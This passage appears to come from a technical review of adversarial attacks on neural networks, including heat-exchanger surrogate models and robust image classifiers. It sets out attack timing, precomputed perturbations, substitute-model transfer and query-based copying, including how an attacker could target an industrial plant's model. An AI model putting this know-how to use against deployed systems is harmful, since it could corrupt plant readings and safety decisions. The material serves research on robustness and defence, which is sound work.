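| Method | Time needed | What fits into one second |
|---|---|---|
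| Gradient steps at 6 ms | 0.6 s for 100 steps | 166 steps |
| Gradient steps at 50 ms | 5 s for 100 steps | 20 steps |
| Jacobian from queries at 2 ms | 0.2 s | 4 Jacobians |
| DE, one changed input | 30 s | Less than one attack |
| DE, ten changed inputs | 5 min | Less than one attack |

With readings every minute, everything except DE with ten changed inputs would fit.

An attacker without a private copy of the model may get only one answer per reading. Measuring the Jacobian would then take almost two minutes, and 6,000 DE queries would take 100 minutes. The operating conditions would have to stay nearly constant throughout, and every query would put a false reading into the plant's records.

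Some models make a single decision based on an entire stream of data, such as speech. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an attacker who can observe only past data and change only future data. Waiting gives the attacker more information but leaves less of the stream to alter. The proposed attack uses reinforcement learning to train a network that repeatedly selects perturbations for the next part of the stream, based on the data observed so far.

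### Doing the work in advance

An attacker can avoid the deadline by computing one universal perturbation beforehand and adding it to every input. *TrackFlood* (2026) does this for video from a moving car. It averages an object detector's gradients over batches of training frames, takes a signed step, and repeats. The resulting perturbation needs no further optimisation when applied to live video, but universal perturbations are generally weaker than those computed for each frame.

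A compromise is to prepare a good starting point. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers whose weights the attacker has. It attacks many images from one class, all with the same target label, and keeps the perturbation that correlates best with the others. When a new image arrives, PGD starts from that perturbation. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that a classifier still labelled correctly.

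| PGD steps | Start from zero | Random start | Prepared start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 28.1 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prepared start saves roughly one step, which matters only when there is time for very few steps. Guesmi and colleagues report much larger savings in time. They say the attack reached 60 per cent success on CIFAR-10 at 200 images per second with the prepared start, and at only 1.4 without it. But in another of their tests, with the same perturbation budget, ordinary PGD reached 70 per cent success at 12 images per second. The step counts are therefore better evidence of the benefit than the claimed speeds.

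The heat exchanger is well suited to computing attacks in advance because only three quantities vary in its normal inputs. An attacker could choose ten values of each and compute an attack for each of the 1,000 combinations. This would take about 83 minutes with PGD at 5 seconds per attack, or 8.3 hours with single-input DE. During operation, the attacker would only have to look up the attack for the nearest combination.

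### What attackers are usually assumed to have

An attacker needs a model to practise on when preparing an attack. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by query access, how detailed the model's answers are, and how much relevant data the attacker has. They treat access to models that someone else has already trained as a separate advantage.

In the most studied setting for transfer attacks, the attacker cannot query the target but has substitute models trained on the same kind of data. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. An outsider who simulates a similar heat exchanger would be in this position. Suya and colleagues also found only one attack designed for services that return just the highest few scores, as many commercial services do.

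Combining a substitute model with queries can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suya and colleagues first attacked four substitutes, then ran Square Attack only on the images where the transfer had failed. The average number of queries fell from 2,317 with Square Attack alone to 117 with the combination, and both methods succeeded on every image.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

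*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists about ten theories of transfer. According to several of them, models trained for the same task come to resemble one another, for example in their gradients, their decision boundaries or the subtle patterns they rely on.

The role of gradients is easy to calculate. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the substitute's gradient and the target's. Moving the input a small distance $\epsilon$ along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by about

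$$\epsilon\,\rho\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert ,$$

which is a share $\rho$ of what the target's own gradient would achieve. With $\rho = 0.5$, the substitute gives as good a direction as 69 random-direction queries on the heat exchanger, or about 100,000 on a photograph with 150,528 inputs. A substitute is therefore worth much more when the input is large.

For simulation surrogates, whether an attack transfers also depends on how the attacker measures success. Two accurate networks approximate the same solver, so an input change that greatly alters the true flow should alter both predictions. Such an attack transfers well under L1, although neither network has made an error. An attack that maximises L3 transfers only if the networks share a weakness, perhaps because their training data had the same gaps.

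Models with similar accuracy can have different gradients. S-DeepONet and POD-DeepONet are about equally accurate on normal inputs, but POD-DeepONet's output hardly changes with heat flux. An attack developed on S-DeepONet that changes only flux values therefore cannot transfer to POD-DeepONet.

The disagreement can help an engineer testing S-DeepONet find likely errors. If POD-DeepONet can ignore the heat flux and remain accurate, the flux must have little effect on the true pressure and velocity over the range in the data. So if altering three flux values changes S-DeepONet's field by 43 per cent, the change is probably an error. POD-DeepONet runs in milliseconds, so the engineer can make this comparison before running the solver to confirm the error.

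Running an attack for longer on the substitute may raise or lower its success on the target. In one of Suya and colleagues' tests, the attack reached 100 per cent success on the local models almost immediately, while its success on the target kept rising for several minutes. In a test on an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell. An attacker who cannot query the target has no reliable way to tell when to stop.

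### What a full field adds when training a substitute

Roy and colleagues trained each heat-exchanger network on 1,236 simulations. An attacker who can query one of these networks could collect the same number of examples in about 2.5 seconds, with far fewer queries than a single DE attack may use. Training a substitute network on these examples would take about seven hours on a graphics processor, the same time as 840 single-input DE attacks. The attacker could train the substitute before any time limit starts and use it for as many attacks as needed.

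Each answer contains 15,908 numbers, but many carry nearly the same information. POD-DeepONet, for example, builds its whole output from 160 coefficients. Even 160 numbers per query provide far more information than an on/off alarm. By comparison, DiSGUIDE, a method for copying classifiers, needs at least 4 million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10, according to Suya and colleagues.

The choice of queries matters as much as their number. If the attacker queries only half-sine heat-flux profiles, the substitute's training data contains no examples of how the target's output changes when one flux value changes alone. The attacker should therefore include profiles with individually altered values, or train the substitute to match measured columns of the target's Jacobian.

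An attacker who can't query the target could instead train a substitute on simulations from a physics solver. At 45 to 90 minutes per case, 1,236 simulations would take 39 to 77 days on one 16-core processor. The substitute would learn the physics but not the particular errors of the plant's network.

### The heat-exchanger transfer results

Roy and colleagues took the attacks that succeeded on each of their four networks and tested them on all four. They report transfer rates of 2 to 36 per cent between different networks and conclude that combining several designs could be an effective defence.

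| Attack computed on | Attacks tried | MIMONet | NOMAD | POD-DeepONet | S-DeepONet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NOMAD | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| POD-DeepONet | 17 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| S-DeepONet | 47 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 39 |

The highest rate between different networks, 36 per cent, is 4 successes out of 11, which is compatible with a true rate from 15 to 65 per cent. The caption's description of these as one-input attacks is probably wrong, because 8, 11, 17 and 47 exactly match the numbers of successful three-input DE attacks in the comparison with PGD.

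A bigger problem is that, for three of the four networks, most attacks failed when reapplied to the network they came from. Roy and colleagues selected only successful attacks, so every attack should succeed again on the same network and inputs. Instead, the success rates were 12.5 per cent for MIMONet, 9.1 for NOMAD, 11.8 for POD-DeepONet and 83 for S-DeepONet.

Each attack may have been applied to a test input other than the one it was designed for. We can check this with the straight-line model of POD-DeepONet from the earlier comparison. An attack on that network moves one inlet reading to one end of its permitted range, and the error exceeds 30 per cent only if the original reading was at least 2.2 standard deviations away from that end. About 15 per cent of random test inputs meet that condition, which would give two or three successes in 17 attempts, and the table shows two.

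S-DeepONet's high rate fits the same explanation. Attacks on it raise flux values near the end of the channel, where the original flux is always close to zero, so the same change should work on many inputs.

If this explanation is right, the table mixes whether an attack works on another network with whether it works on another input, so its low rates are poor evidence that combining networks would protect a plant. Even if the attacks do not transfer, an adaptive attacker could attack the combined prediction directly. Averaging four networks requires four forward passes per query, and computing the gradient of the average requires four backward passes, which would not make such an attack impractical.

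### Black-box attacks on robust classifiers

The transfer attacks on street scenes almost matched white-box attacks, but the models they targeted had no defence. Djilani and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attacks, allowing each input value to change by at most 4/255. Their strongest target was Swin-L, a large transformer. The table shows success rates in per cent. GHOST is a transfer attack, and BASES uses queries to adjust the weights of several substitutes, as the ensemble attack on street scenes does.

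| Attack | Substitutes | Undefended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Standard | 49.36 | 0.53 |
| GHOST | Robust | 17.95 | 8.16 |
| BASES | Standard | 81.08 | 1.26 |
| BASES | Robust | 17.94 | 12.55 |

Attacks made with robust substitutes worked better against the defended model than attacks made with standard ones, but worse against the undefended model. A possible reason is that the gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust substitutes than to those of standard ones. An attacker therefore has to guess how the target was trained, or use a few queries to find out.

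The highest black-box success rate that Djilani and colleagues report on Swin-L is 12.55 per cent. The conditions favoured the attacker because one of the robust substitutes was Swin-B, a smaller model of the same design with the same kind of defence. Square Attack, which uses no substitute, succeeded on 8.65 per cent, and AutoAttack, a standard set of mainly white-box attacks, succeeded on 26 per cent. A researcher who used only black-box attacks would have reported fewer than half the failures that AutoAttack found.

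Djilani and colleagues also tested a combination of a robust network and a standard one. It ranked second among the defences against AutoAttack, but several black-box attacks did better against it than against older, simpler defences. The researchers suggest that substitute models resembling the standard network exposed its weaknesses. This is another reason to doubt that combining different heat-exchanger networks would be a sufficient defence by itself.

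In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image classifiers to make them robust, took ready-made standard versions of the same designs, and tested how well attacks transferred among a selection of these models. Robust targets labelled 48 per cent of images correctly under attacks from standard substitutes, but only 13 per cent under attacks from robust ones. Attacks from robust substitutes also worked better against standard targets, reducing accuracy to 27 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for attacks from standard substitutes. This contradicts Djilani and colleagues, but Awad and colleagues allowed changes four times as large and used a different attack and training method. Some images would have been misclassified without an attack, so the 13 per cent accuracy does not mean that 87 per cent of the attacks succeeded.
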